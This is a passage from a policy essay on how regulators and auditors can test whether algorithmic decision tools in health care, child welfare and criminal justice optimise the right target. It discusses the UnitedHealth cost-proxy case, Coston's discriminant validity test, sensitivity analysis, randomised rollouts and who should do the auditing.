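Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, is better suited to changing a formula for everyone. In *Padfield* (1968), Britain's highest court held that a minister must use a discretionary power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that grants it. If a statute requires an agency to help people according to need but the agency's tool ranks them by cost, a claimant could argue that the tool serves a purpose Parliament never authorised.

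Judges can also find a rule irrational. Universal Credit counts the wages a person receives in each monthly period. When payday fell on a weekend, some workers were paid early, so two months' wages were counted in one period and none in the next. Their benefits rose and fell although their pay had not changed. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the Department for Work and Pensions had acted irrationally in refusing to fix the problem. The department had argued that changing its automated system would be costly and complicated.

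Public bodies in Britain have a further duty to consider equality. South Wales Police used facial-recognition software that alerted officers to possible matches in a crowd. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force, because the police could not delegate their duty. A public agency that buys a tool without asking what it predicts may therefore be in breach of the same duty.

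These remedies are powerful but slow, and they need a claimant who understands what went wrong. They also work best when a tool clearly conflicts with the law. A judge will hesitate to choose between two defensible outcome measures, and when a statute's goals are vague, it may have no clear purpose against which to judge a tool.

### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

On 25 October 2019, soon after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, two New York regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about the target variable of Impact Pro, a tool that the company's Optum division sold to hospitals. The regulators were Linda Lacewell, who ran the state's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the health commissioner. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), they called on the company to investigate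 at once and either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

The regulators objected to the algorithm's objective. They wrote that the algorithm, by relying on past spending, appeared to favour white patients, who had had better access to care. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their view that the discriminatory results, "whether intentional or not", were unlawful in New York. They also required the company to show that the tool did not perpetuate racially disparate impacts.

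UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true but did not answer the regulators' point. The company added that the tool also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors could then address. It described the score as one of many factors in choosing patients, the most important being the doctor's own knowledge (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*).

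Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in the same article whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it. The question is fair, because predicting costs helps an insurer set a budget but is a poor way for a hospital to judge which patients most need a place. But UnitedHealth sold the tool to hospitals for choosing patients, so it can't put all the responsibility on its customers. Burghard also described the tool as a rules-based system rather than AI, which would have mattered under a law limited to AI.

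There seems to be no public record of a finding, penalty or order from the New York investigation. The company worked with the researchers to replace the cost target, but they started before the letter, so the regulators can't take credit for it.

### Should regulators choose the goal?

The exchange supports critics who think that rules on process rarely address a tool's objective. UnitedHealth could have truthfully described its intended use, named cost as the quantity it optimised, documented its data and reported excellent accuracy. A regulator checking for completeness would have found little wrong. Shen and colleagues add that even willing experts lack good general methods for measuring whether a technical objective matches a policy goal, and that the policy goal is often unclear in fields such as criminal justice.

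The opposing view is that regulators should not choose a deployer's goals. A bank may lawfully seek profit, and a hospital may decide to spend a limited budget on preventing emergencies instead of treating the greatest number of illnesses. Regulators usually know less than the deployer about what is feasible. If a regulator prescribed the wrong target variable for every hospital, they would all make the same mistake, and there would be no hospital using a different target to compare them with. Officials could also face political pressure to prescribe targets that favoured particular groups.

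This is persuasive for private deployers choosing among lawful aims. It is much weaker for public agencies, whose goals the legislature has already chosen.

A regulator can reject a bad proxy without choosing a goal for the deployer. It can ask the deployer to name its own goal and show that the target variable fits that goal. A hospital that wants to save money could defend avoidable costs as a target, and one that wants to help the sickest patients could defend chronic conditions. Neither could justify its tool just by showing that it predicts total cost accurately. Existing laws mostly require deployers to state a purpose and describe the tool, but they require little evidence that the tool serves that purpose.

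Deployers could evade such a rule by stating a goal so vague that anything would serve it, or so modest that the tool meets it by definition, such as "to predict spending". Regulators could therefore require a goal that the tool might fail to meet, such as fewer emergency admissions among enrolled patients within a year. This would still not prevent some harms by private firms, since a lender could honestly state that its goal was profit and prove that its tool delivered it. Limits on that goal have to come from other laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection.

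In the EU, much of this could fit into the guidance and templates that officials still have to write before December 2027. Officials could ask providers for evidence, broken down by group, that the quantity a tool optimises rises and falls with the result the tool is meant to bring about. Providers would find this evidence harder to supply than an accuracy figure, and the authorities would have to hire people who can assess it.

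## Testing a deployed tool against its intended goal

Assessing a deployed tool means testing what it predicts, whether that corresponds to the intended outcome, and whether people fare better because an organisation uses it. The evidence is harder to collect for each successive test, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the next.

### Listing the tools and what they predict

The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth divides an audit into four steps. An organisation lists its algorithms, screens them for bias, retrains or withdraws any that fail, and sets up a permanent team to stop the same faults from returning.

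Listing the algorithms can be difficult because many organisations have no central record of them. The playbook's definition of an algorithm includes any quantitative information that someone gives a decision-maker to inform a decision, even a paper scorecard. Staff may not think of a scorecard as an algorithm, so auditors should ask broad questions about how staff make decisions, and search record systems for variables with words like "score", "risk" or "index" in their names.

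For each tool, the auditor then writes down the intended outcome beside the target variable. The tool's users may not know what the target variable is. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a hospital team says that the team's "risk engine" predicts risk, and the auditor finds out only by reading the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's medical costs.

An auditor can confirm such a claim by comparing the tool's scores with later records. If patients with a predicted cost of $10,000 go on to cost about $10,000 on average in every group, the tool predicts what its developer says it predicts. The auditor should also run other checks, because the hospital tool that disadvantaged Black patients would have passed this one.

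### Comparing scores with the intended outcome

Nearly every American emergency department uses the Emergency Severity Index to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The index combines a nurse's judgement of how urgent a case is with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. It is meant to identify patients with conditions that need immediate attention. Resource use is a doubtful proxy for that need because it also varies with race and insurance.

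The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth describes how a large academic hospital tested the index. Emergency doctors and experienced nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes available in the hospital's records. The index was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients.

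The team concentrated on missed cases because a first assessment takes few resources, and a doctor who finds nothing urgent can move on to someone else. But when a care programme has few places, giving one to the wrong patient denies it to another. For such a programme, the playbook recommends that the auditor rank patients by score, divide them into bands such as percentiles, and plot the average of the intended outcome in each band, separately for each group. If one group's line is higher, its members must be sicker than other patients to get the same score. The auditor repeats this with other measures of need, such as blood pressure, because any single measure may be biased.

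The chart requires only scores, later outcomes and group membership, so a regulator can draw it without seeing the model's code, which may be a trade secret. If the records don't include race, an auditor can estimate it from surnames and addresses, though these estimates are more reliable for groups than for individuals.

Somebody has to state the intended outcome before the regulator can know what to plot, because an automated check can't determine which outcome to use. The lines for Black and white patients nearly coincide when the vertical axis shows cost, but they separate when it shows chronic conditions.

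If the lines coincide, people with the same score had the same measured need on average, whatever their group. Random scores would also produce matching lines if the groups were equally sick, so the lines must also rise with the score. Even then, the measure of need may leave out people who never saw a doctor.

One of the playbook's examples shows how better data can help with that. An organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A tool trained on all patients would have treated those without a test result as if their blood sugar were low, so the organisation trained it only on patients with a result. It then used the tool to score everyone and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. In the first results, the tool disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.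 Results from the kits would also help check the tool's main assumption, that untested patients resemble tested ones with the same records.

### Testing for a particular wrong target

An auditor who can't measure the intended outcome may still be able to name something the tool should not predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. *Discriminant validity* is the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture a different concept. For example, a questionnaire for depression should not mainly detect anxiety.

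The auditor chooses one or more *permissible proxies*, such as grades as a sign of success at law school, and an *impermissible proxy*, such as race. A good tool may predict race to some extent, because race and grades can be correlated. The test therefore compares how well the tool predicts each proxy.

The auditor needs the tool's scores and a yes-or-no record of each outcome for the same people. The auditor uses part of the data to fit a separate curve for each outcome, which converts the score into a probability of that outcome (Platt scaling), and then uses the rest to measure how wrong these probabilities are. One measure of error is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%.

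With one permissible proxy, let $\Delta_i$ be person $i$'s loss for the impermissible proxy minus the loss for the permissible one. The null hypothesis is that the tool predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well, so that $E[\Delta] \le 0$. The auditor ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and calculates the Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic

$$W = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)\cdot \mathrm{rank}(|\Delta_i|).$$

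If four people have differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, their ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so $W$ is 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 8. In a large sample, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis if $W$ is high enough, and the tool then passes.

With $M$ permissible proxies, the auditor ranks all $M+1$ losses within each person, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy:

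$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i.$$

If the losses were interchangeable, the average would be about $(M+2)/2$, or 2.5 for three permissible proxies. To test whether the actual average is higher than chance would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles each person's losses and recalculates the average. An auditor who tests several tools or several impermissible proxies must use a stricter threshold, because each additional test is another chance of a false pass.

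### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on American law school data. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three outcomes, gender was predicted worst for 45.7% of people and best for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. Race was predicted best for 91%, so the model did not pass for race. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass for race either.

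The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Platt scaling does not correct for how common an outcome is. In this data, 93% of students were white. Suppose a tool gave every student a random score. After scaling, it would predict about a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades for everyone. For each white student, the log loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for 93% of students, even though the scores were random.

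The conclusion probably still holds for the simple model. Its AU-ROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. The model trained to hide race, however, may have failed the test only because most students were white. A fairer test would measure how much a score improves on a guess made from the base rate alone.

Coston also tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The AU-ROC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so the scores separated defendants by age and race almost as well as by re-arrest. The test gave a p-value of about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race. After correction for running two tests, the threshold for race was 0.025, so COMPAS failed narrowly on race and by a wide margin on age. Defendants under 25 were a minority,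 which may have affected the result for age in the same way as in the law school data.

The test limits the chance of passing a tool that predicts the wrong thing, but not the chance of failing a good tool, which can happen if the sample is too small. Coston therefore treats a failure as inconclusive and advises the auditor to collect more data and, if the tool still fails, to reconsider whether the task and the target variable make sense. A failure can still give a regulator grounds to send the tool back. Coston calls a pass "necessary but not sufficient", because re-arrest may be a poor proxy for crime even if a tool predicts it much better than race.

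The hospital tool would probably have passed a test that treated high cost as the permissible proxy and race as the impermissible one. A test that treated serious illness as the permissible proxy and high cost as the impermissible one would be more useful, but only someone who already suspected the cost target would think to run it.

### Asking what an oracle would say

Comparing columns can't reveal some faults, so Coston and colleagues propose written questions for people deciding whether a predictive tool is justified. The first questions are about the decision itself, and the next are about what the team would ask an oracle that could see the future. For a child-welfare hotline, that might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

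The team then compares the oracle's answer with the outcomes on record. The agency records for every report whether another followed, but families can be reported again without any harm to the child, and this happens more often to poor families and families of colour, whatever the real risk. Removal from home is a more serious event, but the agency observes it only for families it investigated. The team has to identify the families for which each record is likely to be most misleading.

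A team can also apply the usual criteria for construct validity and check whether the measure predicts relevant later events. In child welfare, a team could check whether its measure distinguishes neglect from poverty. Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if the two don't have the same fault.

Questions about *internal validity* call for evidence that each feature plausibly bears on the outcome. For example, an earlier finding of neglect may raise the risk, and regular care from a grandmother may lower it. Questions about *external validity* concern how the people in the training data differ from those the tool will score. Coston and colleagues note that researchers studying lending notably underestimated the differences between groups among all applicants when they measured them only among approved applicants.

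Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist because a list of completed steps can encourage an organisation to deploy by default. They offer only an outline, with invented answers, and say that practitioners still need to help develop it. A team that wants to keep its tool could write persuasive answers to every question, so someone outside the team should read them.

### How wrong would the proxy have to be?

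*Sensitivity analysis* means working out how large a proxy's error would have to be to reverse a conclusion, as in the earlier example of arrests. Liu and colleagues recommend it for evaluations that rely on proxies.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a tool or its workers are better at finding children at risk. Each picks 100 families from the same set of reports, and the agency counts how many are reported again while it takes no action. The tool appears to do better, with 60 families reported again compared with 50 for the workers. Of these, 48 on the tool's list and 20 on the workers' list live in poor districts.

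If the same amount of harm leads to $k$ times as many re-referrals in poor districts as elsewhere, dividing the counts for poor districts by $k$ puts all families on the same scale.

| Overstatement in poor districts ($k$) | Tool's list | Workers' list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 60 | 50 |
| 1.25 | 50.4 | 46 |
| 1.56 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 36 | 40 |

The tool's list is better only if $k$ is below 1.56. The agency could ask specialists to estimate $k$ by examining a random sample of families from both kinds of district. If they put it between 1.1 and 1.3, the conclusion that the tool's list is better is fairly safe. If they put it between 1.2 and 2, the agency doesn't know which list is better and should not claim to. The calculation covers only the error the auditor thought of, so a second fault in the records, such as a difference between large and small families, could still reverse the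 result.

### Measuring the effect of using the tool

A tool can predict the intended outcome perfectly without improving it. To find out whether using the tool helps, an agency has to compare people whose cases were handled with it to similar people whose cases were not.

A staggered rollout does this without permanently denying anyone the tool. Suppose 20 clinics are due to get a tool, and managers draw lots to choose ten that will start in January, while the rest start in July. Both groups used to have 50 avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients every half-year. From January to June, the early clinics have 44 and the late clinics have 48. Admissions fell by two per 1,000 patients even without the tool, so the better estimate is that it prevented four per 1,000, rather than the six a before-and-after comparison of the early clinics would suggest.

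The four prevented admissions are the combined effect of everything introduced in January, including staff training, extra nurses and weekly phone calls. To find the tool's share, managers could set up a third group of clinics that gets the nurses and calls but chooses patients the old way. If these clinics had 45 admissions, the nurses and calls would account for three of the four prevented admissions and the tool for one.

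Liu and colleagues describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that isolated the effect of showing judges a score. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, researchers calculated a pretrial risk score for every case but randomly decided whether the judge saw it. They tracked missed court appearances and new crimes for two years. Showing the score had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall and little effect on what defendants did afterwards, although judges who saw it were somewhat more lenient towards women. Similarly, caseworkers in the earlier pilot largely ignored the job programmes recommended to them, so better predictions would have achieved little in either place.

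A tool had a larger effect in Kentucky, where a law of June 2011 required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a cash payment unless they gave a reason for not doing so. According to Liu and colleagues, a study by Albright of records from 2009 to 2013 found that judges became more lenient overall, but more so towards white defendants. The short-term increase in release without a cash payment was 30% larger for white defendants than for Black defendants at low risk, and 62% larger at moderate risk. After adjusting for differences between judges over time, the increase was still 25% smaller for Black defendants. A test of the score's accuracy could not have revealed this gap, although the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed in 2011.

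Trials of decision-support tools often need to be very large. Suppose following a tool's advice would change the decision for one patient in ten and cut these patients' average risk of an emergency admission from 30% to 20%. If 10% of all patients would otherwise be admitted, the overall rate falls only to 9%. A trial would need about 13,500 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The hospital could instead ask staff for a provisional decision on each patient, and randomise only the cases where that decision differs from the tool's advice. It would need about 300 such cases in each arm, or some 6,000 patients in total. This smaller trial tests whether the tool's advice is better than the staff's provisional decisions, but not how staff would behave after seeing its scores.

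Results can also change when a programme grows. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because its limited staff took longer to reach patients when there were more of them. Staff may also pay closer attention to a tool when they know researchers are watching.

### What to monitor after the launch

Suppose a hospital replaces many clinic visits with phone appointments that cost half as much. A tool that predicts spending will soon rank patients who use the phone as needing less care, although they are as ill as before. If the developer retrains the tool on the new bills, it may predict spending very accurately. The hospital will notice the problem only if it checks again how well spending reflects patients' need for care, for example by having doctors examine a fresh sample of patients every year.

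The hospital should also monitor who is being scored, how the records are made, how often staff override the tool for each group, and how many places are available. New imaging equipment or a move from treating children to treating the elderly can affect performance, according to the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth. Agencies also need to watch for new uses, since courts may adopt a score for one decision and let it influence another. Liu and colleagues give the example of pretrial risk scores affecting plea bargaining.

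A tool can appear inaccurate because the help patients received worked. Suppose it correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of admission, and weekly calls then cut that risk to 20%. A simple monitoring report will show a predicted risk twice as high as the actual one. Before anyone adjusts the tool, the hospital should check its predictions against admissions among patients with similar scores who got no calls, such as those not selected in a lottery for places.

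Targets for staff can make monitoring data unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite child welfare research in which caseworkers altered the information they entered to get the result they wanted, because the system left them little other discretion. A manager who looked only at the scores would think the population's risks had changed. Comparing a sample of entries with the original case notes would show that caseworkers had changed what they entered.

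### Testing advice from a language model

A language model that advises on care places has no explicit target variable, so an auditor has to infer its goal from the advice it gives. The auditor should test the whole set-up that staff use, including the model version, instructions and documents. The newer models in Zhang and Coston's experiment wrote far better child-welfare code once the request described the practical setting, so the auditor should not assume that a good result with one set of instructions will hold with another.

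When a tool gives advice in prose, the auditor first has to turn that advice into something countable. The auditor could give the model each patient's notes many times, as Zhang and Coston did with their requests, and record the share of replies that recommend a place. The auditor can then treat that share as a score and plot it against an independent assessment of need, as for a predictive model, or use it in Coston's test.

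An auditor can edit patients' notes to test what drives the model's advice. Suppose the auditor takes the notes of 100 patients, writes four versions of each that differ only in the number of illnesses and the size of past bills, and asks the model which patients most need help. The table gives invented results for the share of replies that recommend a place.

| | Low past bills | High past bills |
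|---|---|---|
| Few illnesses | 10% | 45% |
| Many illnesses | 40% | 85% |

Higher bills raise the share by 35 to 45 percentage points, and more illnesses by 30 to 40. The model therefore gives bills at least as much weight as illness, though the question was about need. The hospital could tell the model to ignore bills, then rerun the test. Some edited notes will be unrealistic, so the auditor should also check whether the pattern holds in real notes.

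This tests the advice but not its effect on the people who read it. To measure that effect, a hospital could adapt the design of Anthropic's trial with expert analysts. It could take cases on which independent doctors already agree, randomly give staff right or wrong advice about them, and count how often staff follow the wrong advice. It should use past cases, so that no patient loses care because of the test. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital will have to repeat both tests, since the hospital's instructions may affect the new model differently.

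### Who should do the testing?

The deployer has the records, knows how staff use the tool, and can test it before anyone is harmed, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. It could test the tool repeatedly and report only the test that the tool passed. If a worthless tool has a 5% chance of passing each time, 14 attempts on fresh data give it about a 51% chance of passing at least once. Coston warns against altering models, features or proxies until a test gives the desired result. The deployer's tests are more credible if it publishes the measure, the sample and the threshold beforehand.

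A paid auditor has some independence from the deployer, but not much if the deployer chooses the auditor and can hire another next year. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, studied the audit rules for large online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. They warn that traditional audit firms may reduce ambitious methods to standard procedures, or lose them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Welfare tools differ from platforms, but the same commercial pressures would probably affect their audits. It is much easier for an auditor on a short deadline to confirm an accuracy figure than to find out how ill 300 patients are.

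*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators. A government would set the results it wants, such as a limit on unjustified differences between groups in hiring. To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve those results. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write rules, inspect data and collect fines. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that fell short.

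Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invest in better tests, and officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But a private regulator would also have a reason to please the companies that pay it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and cite two failures of oversight, by the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and by the American aviation authority before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The paper lists affiliations with OpenAI for Hadfield and Anthropic for Clark, so both had ties to the industry they wanted to regulate. Those ties don't make their argument wrong, but governments should also want to hear it from people without such ties.

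Another difficulty with applying the plan to decision-support tools is that the government would judge private regulators by some measured result, which could also be a bad proxy. If it judged them by the accuracy of hospitals' cost predictions, the regulators would compete to make those predictions accurate at the lowest price. The plan seems best suited to results that officials can observe directly, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank approves.

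A public body has the strongest legal powers and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it inspects. Yet the state runs many of these tools, and a department that has promised large savings from one is a poor judge of it. An audit office or ombudsman that answers to the legislature would be more independent, but it would need to be able to hire people with the right skills.

These testers all need data. Terzis and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms pose, and that the platforms must supply the data or an effective alternative. If researchers had a similar right to data about tools that allocate care or benefits, they would no longer have to rely on a hospital's goodwill. The hospital could keep the records on its own computers and let researchers run their analysis there, which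 would protect patients' privacy.

The deployer should not pick the cases, no matter who does the testing. An outside body could draw the random sample, including people the agency turned away, for an independent assessment of need. One specialist spending half an hour on each file could assess 300 cases in about four weeks.
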